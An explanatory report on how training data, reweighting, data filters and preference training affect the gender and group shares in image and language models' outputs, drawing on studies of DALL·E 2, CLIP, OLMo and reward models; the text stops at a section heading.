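Co-occurrence in LAION-400M predicts much of the gender bias in models trained on that kind of data, so the most direct way to change the share of each group in a model's output is to change its training data. A developer can remove examples, add new ones, or make some count more than others during training, which is called reweighting. Reweighting needs no new images and expresses the target shares as weights in the training loss.

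### Reweighting the engineers

The developer multiplies the loss on each picture by a weight, which is the group's target share divided by its share of the corpus. For equal shares among the 800 men and 200 women in the engineer pictures, each man gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each woman gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With w again as the share of women that the model produces, its average loss becomes

−0.5 log w − 0.5 log (1 − w),

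which is lowest at w = 0.5. The model still copies its corpus, but the corpus now behaves as if it held 500 men and 500 women.

Those 500 women are still only 200 different pictures. Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It gives the number of equally weighted pictures that would be about as informative as the weighted set. The smaller the group, the faster it falls:

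| Women among 1,000 engineers | Weight per woman | Weight per man | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 640 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.526 | 190 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.505 | 40 |

In the last row, each picture of a woman counts as much as 50 unweighted copies. OpenAI found that predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training pictures, and that all the reproduced pictures had many near-duplicates in the training data. A heavy weight acts much like duplication, so a developer who makes ten pictures count for half the data risks training a model that reproduces those pictures. Reweighting also can't help a group with no examples in the data, such as engineers in wheelchairs.

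The weights also have to produce the intended gender split among the captions that resemble users' prompts. In the earlier example based on Seshadri and colleagues' caption rates, 560 of the men and 64 of the women have captions that leave gender open. Weights of 0.625 for men and 2.5 for women change these counts to 350 and 160, so a model that learned its response to "an engineer" from the open captions would show 31% women. To reach 50%, the developer would have to weight the women with open captions by about 4.9 and the men with open captions by about 0.56.

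### Many traits, one weight per picture

Suppose that 400 of the 800 men wear hard hats but only 20 of the 200 women do. After reweighting by gender, half the men and a tenth of the women still wear them, because every woman's weight rose by the same factor. To remove this association as well, and keep hard hats as common as in the original data, the developer needs a separate weight for each combination of gender and headgear. Each picture of a woman in a hard hat then has a weight of 10.5, and all the variety in that group comes from 20 pictures.

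Ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 combinations for each gender, so most of the combinations for women would have no examples. Girrbach and colleagues used more than 2,000 words for people in their test, and a developer balancing a corpus by hand would cover only a fraction of them. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) balanced news sentences for 60 occupations when it continued the training of models that fill in missing words.

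That work used counterfactual data augmentation, a method that avoids heavy weights in text. For every sentence such as "the guy programmed at his computer", software adds a copy about a woman. Each gender then appears equally often, both overall and alongside every other word, including words that nobody thought to list. But the software swaps gender even where the facts depend on it, so it would turn a true sentence about a Catholic priest into a false one about a woman. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* that such copies may fit real-world text poorly and weaken a model's command of language. They add context to the swapped sentences to make them more like the original training data.

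### The filter that removed women from DALL·E 2's data

Developers also change each group's share of the training data without meaning to. Before releasing DALL·E 2 in 2022, OpenAI built classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from its corpus of several hundred million captioned pictures. It set them to catch nearly everything objectionable, even if they also removed many acceptable pictures. The classifiers removed about 5% of the corpus, and most of the removed pictures did not break the company's content policy.

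To check the effect, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It suggested that women appear in sexualized contexts on the web more often than men do, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

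These overall rates are too close together to explain the CEO pictures. They would lower the share of women among the 1,000 engineers from 20% to 18.6%. Either the filter removed a larger share of women from the pictures from which the model learned to depict CEOs, or the generator exaggerated a small change.

OpenAI repaired the skew by reweighting. It explained the idea with a corpus of equal numbers of cats and dogs, from which a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Cats now outnumber dogs two to one, and doubling the loss on every dog picture restores the balance. For real pictures, where nobody has listed the affected categories, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, with equal numbers drawn from each. The weight is the odds:

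weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight equal to the odds, 0.8/0.2 = 4. By Bayes' rule, these odds equal the image's frequency in the unfiltered set divided by its frequency in the filtered one, so multiplying the filtered frequency by the weight gives the unfiltered frequency.

The classifier used to reweight the filtered data must not be too accurate. Filtering raises the relative frequency of every surviving picture by the same factor, so a classifier that had learned the filter exactly would give them all the same weight, and the reweighting would have no effect. OpenAI used a simple classifier that could recognize broad kinds of picture but was uncertain about individual ones. Surviving pictures of the kinds that the filter often removed therefore get more weight, to make up for the missing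 ones.

With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their unfiltered values, and the retrained model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. OpenAI aimed only to restore that behavior and described bias in the original data as a difficult problem beyond the scope of this work, so success meant returning to a model that drew more men than women as CEOs. Someone with a fairer target could use the same method with a reference collection that has the desired shares instead of the unfiltered set, but would first have to choose and build that collection.

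For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. By default, the people in DALL·E 3's pictures still tended to look White, young and female, and OpenAI rewrote prompts to vary the people's appearance.

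### Balancing a billion captioned images

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested deliberate balancing on a large scale. They trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, most of them on a billion image-caption pairs. Their algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), calculates a weight for every pair automatically. Let s be 1 if an example shows a given group and 0 if not, let π be that group's target share, and let y be 1 if the example involves a given role. M4 looks for weights q that keep two averages close to zero:

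- the average of q(s − π), for every group, which removes representation skew;
- the average of q(s − π)y, for every group and role, which removes association skew.

Among the weights that do this, it selects those closest to uniform. The researchers then used each weight as the probability of keeping the example, because earlier work found that dropping examples tends to work better than multiplying their losses by the weights.

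If the target is equal shares of women and men, applying M4's conditions to the 2,000 pictures of engineers and nurses would keep all 200 women and 200 of the men among the engineers, and all 100 men and 100 of the women among the nurses. That discards 70% of the pictures. In the real corpus, the researchers had to drop only about 10%, presumably because most web images show no person in a listed occupation.

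The researchers also varied when each model saw the balanced data. Some models saw it only for the first 10% or 90% of training, and others only for the last 10% or 90%. To measure representation skew, they compared how strongly a model matched ordinary photographs, most of them without people, to "man" and to "woman". This skew depended on which data the model had seen last, even if that was only a tenth of its training. Association skew between gender and occupation instead changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, regardless of the order.

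A short round of extra training on balanced data can therefore correct how often a model defaults to men, but it does much less to change which jobs the model links to men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend using balanced data from the start, but anyone who begins with a finished model would have to retrain it to follow that advice, which is expensive.

Stereotypes can also return through objects that the balancing did not cover. Even if half the pilots in the data are women, cockpits look like machinery, and machinery may appear mostly with men elsewhere. The researchers asked a language model to suggest such proxies, including "computer" and "briefcase", and balanced gender against them too. Compared with balancing the occupations alone, this reduced representation skew further but made association skew worse. They attribute this to the added conditions competing with the original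 ones when no set of weights can satisfy them all. If so, using an algorithm to choose the weights does not solve the hard-hat problem.

Balancing made the models better at classifying images but worse at matching photographs to captions. The researchers traced both changes to the removal of pictures with people, who are rare in the classification tests but appear in more than 40% of the photographs in one of the matching tests. The models recognized gender as well as before, so their gains in fairness did not come from losing that ability.

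The loss of quality disappeared in a further experiment that used a newer design (SigLIP), ten billion training examples and a filter that removed badly matched captions. Balancing raised ImageNet classification accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the model ranked a correct caption among its top five 87.1% of the time, up from 86.0%. To measure association skew, the researchers showed the model one man and one woman and asked which had a given job. The table gives the largest gap for any occupation between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

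| Test photographs | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

The balancing had targeted this specific association, but 72% to 88% of the gap remained. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing data helps but is not enough alone. Image generators may respond differently to balancing. Some researchers also doubt that weights have much effect on very large models, because a model that can fit every example perfectly will do so whatever the weights are. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reply that models trained on billions of examples process each one only a few times and never fit them all perfectly.

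### Quality filters and the people they exclude

Developers commonly use filters like the one that helped SigLIP. Most web data is of little use for training, so they discard much of it using automatic measures of quality. These measures can treat groups differently, even though nobody designed them to judge people.

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited the standard filter for captioned images, using data from DataComp, a public benchmark for building such datasets. The filter uses CLIP to score how well each caption matches its image and keeps the best 30%. Among images with a single face, software classified 42.1% more people as men than as women before filtering and 63.9% more afterward, so the share classified as women fell from 41% to 38%. The filter was especially likely to remove images of older women. It also removed captions with words for LGBTQ+ identities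 at higher rates than captions with other identity words, and it favored websites from Western countries. The paper calls this exclusion amplification, because groups that were already scarce lost more.

The filter also strengthened gender associations. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also mentioned men, while captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they also mentioned women. Part of the difference between groups may come from the websites, since some have better captions than others. The labels are also only estimates made by software. But a model trained on the filtered data learns the resulting proportions whatever caused them.

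Filtering images for beauty can instead raise the share of women. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores how attractive a picture is and helped select the training data for early versions of Stable Diffusion. The top-rated images had more captions mentioning women than chance would predict, and fewer mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people. Among about 625,000 top-rated images, 15,706 had "woman" or "women" in the caption, 102 had "gay", nine had "transgender" and none had "nonbinary". Taylor and colleagues interpret this as reflecting the male gaze of Western art history, so the extra pictures of women do little for inclusion.

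*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten text filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves. One filter that tests whether a page is in English was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as those associated with Northern Europe, even though all of them had already passed another English test. Some of the removed pages contained a second language, and others had foreign names that led the filter to misidentify the language. A copy of the quality filter used for GPT-3, set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, removed 33% of those by home inspectors. Set to keep only the top tenth, it kept 38% of those by news correspondents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five filters that compared text with supposedly good writing such as Wikipedia. The filters did not always benefit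 the powerful, since they generally favored individuals' pages over those of organizations, and a country's wealth made no significant difference.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public text corpora for African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans speak. In one widely used corpus, it appeared in only 0.007% of documents. Of 16 filters, 13 were more likely to remove it than to remove the mainstream English associated with White Americans.

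Loosening the filters would not necessarily represent these speakers better. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to judge such texts from C4, a filtered web corpus. The judges thought that 51% of the texts with recognizable features of the dialect were probably not by native speakers, including some advertisements that imitated the dialect. They considered 28.9% inappropriate for a model to generate and said that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes, though they often disagreed about which ones. Giving these texts more weight would make the imitations count more, along with the genuine examples.

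Filters for offensive text cause a problem similar to DALL·E 2's. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared four of them on web sentences that at least one of the four had flagged. A list of sexual words that the makers of C4 had used flagged 61.4% of the sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. It flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Because of how the sentences were selected, these rates are far higher than they would be across a whole corpus. The gaps between groups are more informative, but they depend on the filter. A list of slurs flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones.

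Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences in a sample of 500. Two people are too few to settle what a corpus should contain, and the sample deliberately included many sentences that the automatic systems disagreed on. Still, a developer can check how a filter affects each group before training a model. For example, OpenAI counted words across its whole corpus in only a few minutes.

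### Pretraining language models on altered text

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether training data causes stereotypes by returning to an early point in a model's training, changing the next batch of text and training again. Comparing corpora with finished models cannot prove that the data caused a stereotype. They used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter sizes of OLMo 2, a language model whose makers published its data and intermediate versions.

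Their test was to identify who the pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". A model counts as biased if it answers correctly more often when the pronoun fits the stereotype. The researchers picked the professions for which the model showed this bias, found the documents in the next training batch that mentioned them, and changed every stereotypical pronoun to the opposite gender. Training on the altered batch reduced the gap in both models, for professions stereotyped as male and as female. The pronouns in the training data are therefore one cause of the bias, though Nadkarni and colleagues caution that they are not the only one. The researchers trained the smaller model on altered text for only 500 steps and the larger for 150, and measured the result immediately. If language models resemble CLIP, further training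 on unaltered text would gradually undo the change.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured bias throughout training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "lazy" or "diligent" in a sentence about Italy, and counted how often a model gave the stereotyped version a higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, most of the preference for stereotypes appeared in about the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was acquiring basic language skills. The bias then stayed roughly level, even through preference training.

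They also compared 25 models of the same size that other researchers had trained on different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both sets of sentence pairs but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top tenth of documents by a quality score raised the overall bias score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for another.

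Differences of this size are hard to interpret. When Yahia and colleagues examined ten smaller models trained on identical data with different random starting points, the same score had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. Two such models would typically differ by about 1.7 points, so the drop of 1.85 could easily be chance, and the rise of 3.70 is only moderately strong evidence of a real change. For stereotypes about physical appearance, the ten models differed by as much as 19 points. An auditor who examines a single training run could therefore attribute a chance improvement to a new data mixture.

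Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective correction has to happen during pretraining. They show that stereotypes form early and survive the usual later stages, but those stages were not designed to remove them. None of the 25 mixtures was designed to represent groups in chosen proportions, either. The experiments show that cleaning data does not also make it fairer, but they leave open how well a language model would turn out if its developers balanced the corpus from the first step of pretraining.

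Adding text may be more practical than removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested both on a different problem, how text about AI affects language models' behavior. Adding synthetic documents with positive examples produced most of the improvement, and filtering the rest of the corpus contributed too little to justify its complexity. The same approach could supply examples missing from the data, such as engineers in wheelchairs, which reweighting cannot do. But the developer would have to check the new documents carefully, because a model used to write them introduces its own stereotypes, as Gemma did when Kattamuri and colleagues had it extend a set of lightly stereotyped instructions.

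## Rewarding one answer at a time: why it cannot fix group shares

Developers usually adjust a finished model with preference training, which costs far less than retraining it on a new corpus. This works for faults that a judge can see in a single output, such as a rude answer or a hand with six fingers, but a skewed group share is visible only across many outputs. *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) reports that when Stable Diffusion XL was prompted for 100 pictures of a doctor, 6 showed women, and of 100 pictures of an engineer, none did. No single picture of a male engineer is unfair, so a judge who sees one picture at a time has no reason to mark any of them down.

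Showing raters two pictures at once, as developers usually do, hardly helps. If 6% of the pictures of doctors show women, only about 11% of random pairs contain one man and one woman, and the pictures of engineers provide no such pairs.

### Why the best share is all or nothing

Suppose a judge gives pictures of women engineers an average reward of r_w and pictures of men r_m. If w is the share of women, the model's average reward is

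w·r_w + (1 − w)·r_m = r_m + w(r_w − r_m).

The average reward is a straight line in w, the share of pictures that show women, so it is highest at one end. If pictures of women score higher, the best share is 100%, and if pictures of men score higher, it is 0%. If the two score the same, every share earns the same reward. No choice of the scores r_w and r_m makes 50%, or any other mixed share, the single best answer. Having the judge flip a coin for each picture and reward whichever gender comes up doesn't help either, because both genders then earn the same reward on average.

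*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues that if one text has the highest reward, a language model that maximizes average reward writes only that text, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

Equal rewards do not guarantee that shares stay the same, either. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives how probabilities change during idealized training with no penalty and no sampling noise. The push on each outcome is its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, so a common outcome gains faster than a rare one with the same reward.

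Suppose an image model produces 40% good pictures of male engineers, 10% good pictures of female engineers and 50% faulty pictures, and a judge gives 1 to every good picture and 0 to every faulty one. According to Sinha and colleagues' equation, by the time training has cut the faulty pictures to 1%, women's share of the good pictures has fallen from 20% to about 3%, even though the judge treats men and women the same. The drift depends on the faulty pictures, because without them every output would get the same reward and nothing would change.

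Sinha and colleagues correct this by dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurs in the current batch. Equally good outcomes then become equally common. But the reward for a picture now depends on the other pictures in the batch, so the judge no longer scores one output at a time.

### What the KL penalty changes

With the usual KL penalty included, and with q for the model in training and p₀ for the base model, training maximizes

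Σ q(x) r(x) − β · KL(q ‖ p₀).

To find the best q, define a new distribution

q*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(x) and substituting it into the objective turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q*).

The first term does not depend on q, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when q equals q*. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the same result with derivatives and notes that the optimum never gives zero probability to anything the base model can produce. The penalty therefore prevents complete erasure, but it also prevents training from adding anything the base model never produces, such as an engineer in a wheelchair.

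If the reward depends only on the group shown, each group's trained share is proportional to p₀ · exp(r/β), where p₀ is now the group's share in the base model. A mixed target is therefore possible after all, because the penalty is curved where the average reward is straight. To reach a target share t, a group needs the reward

r = β · log(t/p₀),

plus any constant that is the same for all groups. This formula contains the base model's share, which differs from prompt to prompt.

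In the running example, women are 20% of the engineers, so the odds of a woman are 1 to 4. Reaching 50% means multiplying the odds by 4, which takes a bonus for women of β log 4, or about 1.39β. Nurses are 90% women, so the same bonus raises their odds from 9 to 1 to 36 to 1, and the share of women to about 97%. The odds of a woman are 36 times as high for nurses as for engineers both before and after training. A uniform bonus can raise the share of women in every job without changing this measure of the association between gender and job.

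The result also depends heavily on β. When β is 0.1, the right bonus for the engineers is 0.139. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps that bonus and changes only β.

| β | Women among engineers | Women among nurses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 99% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A developer could set a separate reward for every prompt. For the nurses, men would get a bonus of about 2.2β. But the developer would need to know the base model's shares for every prompt users might write, and these change with small differences in wording. One of Seshadri and colleagues' prompts for an attorney gave mostly men and another gave mostly women. To bring both to 50%, the reward would have to offset the base model's skew under each wording, so the same picture of a woman attorney would earn a bonus under the first and a deduction under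 the second.

A judge who ignores gender does no better. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) observe in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the base model, whatever the value of β. They propose raising the reward of good outputs that the base model rarely produces until all good outputs are equally likely, which is the formula above with equal targets. They tested this on language models and on a model that designs molecules, aiming for variety in general and not for particular group shares.

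The formula implies that if the base model already matches the target, the required bonus is zero, so a judge who is indifferent to gender will preserve the balance, at least at the optimum.

### Small preferences become large majorities

In ordinary preference training, nobody sets the bonus by hand. The reward comes from raters' choices, and the usual method sets the difference between two rewards to the logarithm of the odds that raters choose one output over the other. If a fraction c of raters choose the woman from two otherwise equal pictures, training multiplies the odds of a woman by

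(c / (1 − c))^(1/β).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. In their example, the base model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and 80% of people prefer one of them. With β at 0.1, the trained model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

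For the engineers, with the same β, raters would have to choose the woman in 53.5% of comparisons to bring the share of women to 50%. If they chose her 50% of the time, the share would stay at 20%, and if they chose her 60% of the time, it would rise to 94%. A developer probably couldn't control raters' choices that finely.

These figures describe the theoretical optimum, and real training usually stops short of it. But Slocum and colleagues saw the same tendency in a 7-billion-parameter model they trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. When they asked it for short stories about a doctor, it kept using the same name, gender and family relationship. Their method adds a separate weight on variety, which can reduce the exponent to 1. The outputs then reflect the raters' preferences in proportion,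 apart from the base model's influence. That removes the exaggeration, but if 80% of raters choose the male engineer, the method still favors men by 4 to 1.

Raters may also favor whatever is already common. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which annotators tended to choose answers that were more likely under a base model, even among answers matched for correctness. If raters judged engineers this way, the reward would include a term such as ε log p₀, and the trained shares would be proportional to p₀ raised to the power 1 + ε/β. When ε equals β, the exponent is 2 and an 80/20 split becomes 94/6, as it would if the model were sampled at a temperature of 0.5.

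### What existing reward models favor

Many publicly shared reward models favor gender stereotypes. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) gave such models pairs of sentences that continue a short text, one stereotypical and the other the reverse. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 scored the gender stereotypes significantly higher and none scored the reverse higher. The results for occupational stereotypes were the same. For race, seven models favored the stereotype and seven favored the reverse.

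A second test used sentences that differed only in a pronoun. Of the 16 models, six favored the male version, four favored the female version, and six showed no clear preference. Skywork, a widely used model, scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, though changing the instructions reduced this to about 61%. Eurus scored the female version higher than the male one in 65% of pairs, but it scored gender-neutral wording above female wording in 83% of comparisons and above male wording in 86%.

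Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train any language models with these rewards, so the effect on group shares is unknown. But the disagreement between reward models suggests that two developers with the same base model could unintentionally push its group shares in opposite directions.

### Animal stories with hardly any female characters

A preference for neutral wording might explain a result from the University of Washington. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six language models continue a story in which a talking animal says it must go to the river, farm, kitchen or store. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the prompt gave no hint of its gender. Software then identified the pronouns that referred to the animal.

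Across 23,800 stories, 57% of the animals were neutral or had no gender, 41% were male and 2% were female. The neutral stories used "it" or repeated the animal's name, and almost none used "they" for a single animal. Cats accounted for more than half of the female characters. Of 3,400 stories about bears, eight had a female bear. Neither the setting nor the temperature made much difference, but the choice of model did:

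| Author | Neutral or no gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

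The figures for people come from The Pudding (2025), a data journalism outlet that had more than 1,300 people complete nearly the same story, using only the river version. In the models' river stories, which are the closest comparison, 66% of the animals were neutral, 32% male and 3% female. The models wrote female animals about a fifth as often as people did.

Finkley and colleagues suggest that developers use neutrality to guard against gender bias, and that this has nearly erased female characters. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh calls this explanation "our hypothesis", since outsiders cannot see how most of these developers train their models.

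Suppose a judge marks down every story that assumes a gender, and penalizes "he" and "she" equally. Under the reward formula, male and female animals then become rarer by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. If the shares started at those in the human survey, raising the neutral stories to 66% would leave about 9% female animals, three times as many as the models wrote. A neutrality rule could therefore explain the neutral stories but not most of the shortage of female animals, unless the base models already wrote far fewer of them than people do.

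The differences between models also fit the hypothesis poorly. If neutral characters mainly replaced female ones, the most neutral models would probably have the lowest share of females among animals with a gender. OLMo 3 was the most neutral, yet its share came closest to people's. GPT-5.1 and Gemini were the least neutral and had very few females. Six models are too few to settle the matter.

### Open models before and after training

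A direct test would run the animal prompts on a model before and after preference training. The closest available experiment concerns people in jobs. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, whose developers publish the model as it stood after each stage of training. The base model goes through three further stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers; DPO; and reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics. The researchers asked each version to write about people in 15 occupations, without specifying gender, and another model inferred the gender from the text.

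The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on examples therefore produced most of the increase, before training used any rewards or preferences. The later increases are less certain because the uncertainty ranges for the three stages overlap widely.

The occupations remained in a stereotyped order, with secretaries and nurses most likely to be women and carpenters and mechanics least likely. Multiplying all odds by 3.14 would raise a share of 20% to 44% and a share of 90% to 97%, much like the uniform bonus in the worked example. But Gadhia and colleagues assumed a uniform shift by estimating a single multiplier per stage for all occupations, so their estimates cannot show that the shift was uniform.

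The cause is still unknown. In the fine-tuning data, words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. An audit of that data may have missed an earlier source. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, report that this version of OLMo 3 had already been fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning examples. The base model was also prompted to continue a first-person description, while the later versions followed an instruction, and this difference alone may have changed some of the characters' genders.

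Some of the surplus of women predates preference training. In nearly all of 84 occupations, the base model already wrote about women more often than US labor statistics would predict. Zheng and colleagues found that 77% to 100% of the CEOs generated by commercial models were women. That surplus may also have begun before preference training, but outsiders cannot check without the base models. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and preference training caused the surplus in their stories, because 82% of the main characters written by GPT-2 XL, which predates these methods, were men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from newer models in size, age and training corpus, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

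Other comparisons give mixed results. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) found less gender bias in the job recommendations of instruction-tuned Llama models than in those of base models from the same family. But the base models gave only about a tenth as many recommendations, so their shares are harder to estimate. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examined the internal signals of Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images as input. For jobs stereotyped as female, the signal associated with women faded before it reached the output. The signal faded in the base model and faded more in the tuned one, so in this case tuning seems to have amplified a pattern from pretraining.

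### Does preference training narrow variety?

Training can make the outputs more alike even without changing which gender is most common. Karouzos and colleagues had versions of OLMo 3 answer each prompt 16 times, on 15 kinds of task, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each training stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
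|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |

The Think version, which reasons at length before answering, learned from the outputs of only two other models. That probably explains why it lost so much variety early, which left DPO little to remove. A third set of models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. Rewards therefore did not cause most of the narrowing in these models, but they did narrow answers where the theory most strongly predicts it. On a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct version, probably by concentrating its answers on the most common correct method.

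Training does not always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models vary their answers more than the human texts they should match, and that fine-tuning can correct variety in either direction. Gadhia and colleagues found more variety after training than before it, in the same model family that Karouzos and colleagues studied, though the unusual prompt for the base model may explain this. When the prompt stated the character's gender, stories about men became more varied at every stage. Stories about women gained less variety from fine-tuning, and after the two later stages they were not significantly more varied than the base model's.

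## Training on the whole distribution of outputs

When a judge scores outputs one at a time, average reward alone cannot make a mixed group share, such as 50% women, the single best result. Researchers have avoided this problem by calculating the training signal from the model's probability of choosing each group or from a whole batch of outputs. Either approach can make a mixed share the optimum.

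### A steering token for each group

Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, gave a language model an extra token, called a steering token, for each group. The model produces one of these tokens before writing its answer. If the answer always matches the token, the share of answers about women equals the probability of the token for women.

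Training sets that probability with a loss on the steering tokens alone:

KL(target shares ‖ the model's probabilities for the steering tokens).

If the target is 50% women, the loss is lowest when the token for women has a probability of 0.5. The loss can be computed without a classifier or a count of finished answers, because a language model's token probabilities are directly available.

A second loss ties the text to the token. It uses Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference training that learns from answers individually labeled desirable or undesirable instead of comparing answers in pairs. The desirable answers in the training data follow the target shares, and each begins with its group's token. Each desirable answer comes with an undesirable one that is about a different group and begins with that group's token. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses.

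To answer a prompt, the program draws a steering token according to the learned probabilities, and the model continues from that token. The learned probabilities can vary by occupation, as a workforce target requires, whereas drawing each token with 50% probability would need no training.

Jiang and colleagues tested four models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They asked questions such as "What is the gender of the nurse?" in 100 wordings for each of 25 British and 14 American occupations. For gender, they trained the models toward workforce shares and, separately, toward equal shares. They also trained toward equal shares for five racial categories and for three moods (positive, negative and neutral). The error is the average gap between a group's share of the answers and its target, so an 80/20 split has an error of 0.3 against equal shares. The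 table gives the average error over all six tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.267 | 0.238 | 0.222 | 0.280 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.311 | 0.247 | 0.250 | 0.319 |
| Fine-tuning on examples in the target shares | 0.135 | 0.102 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 0.333 | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.307 |
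| Steering tokens | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.103 |

Stating the target in the prompt increased the average error for every model. On the mood test, Qwen2.5-7B had an error of 0.444 for every occupation, which is what a model scores if it gives the same mood every time. Prompting may fail because the model writes each answer separately, with no record of the others to balance it against.

Ordinary fine-tuning did much better, and for equal gender shares it came close to the new method. On the American occupations, Qwen2.5-7B had an error of 0.051 after fine-tuning and 0.061 with steering tokens. Even a perfectly balanced model would have an error of about 0.04 over 100 answers by chance, so neither method could have improved much further. Steering tokens helped this model more with workforce targets, where its error on the same occupations was 0.086, compared with 0.247 after fine-tuning.

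The benefit extended to occupations outside the training data. After training only on the British occupations, Qwen2.5-7B had an error of 0.050 on the American ones when the target was equal shares. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher error on this test, 0.134, compared with 0.101 for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why preference optimization chose a single gender

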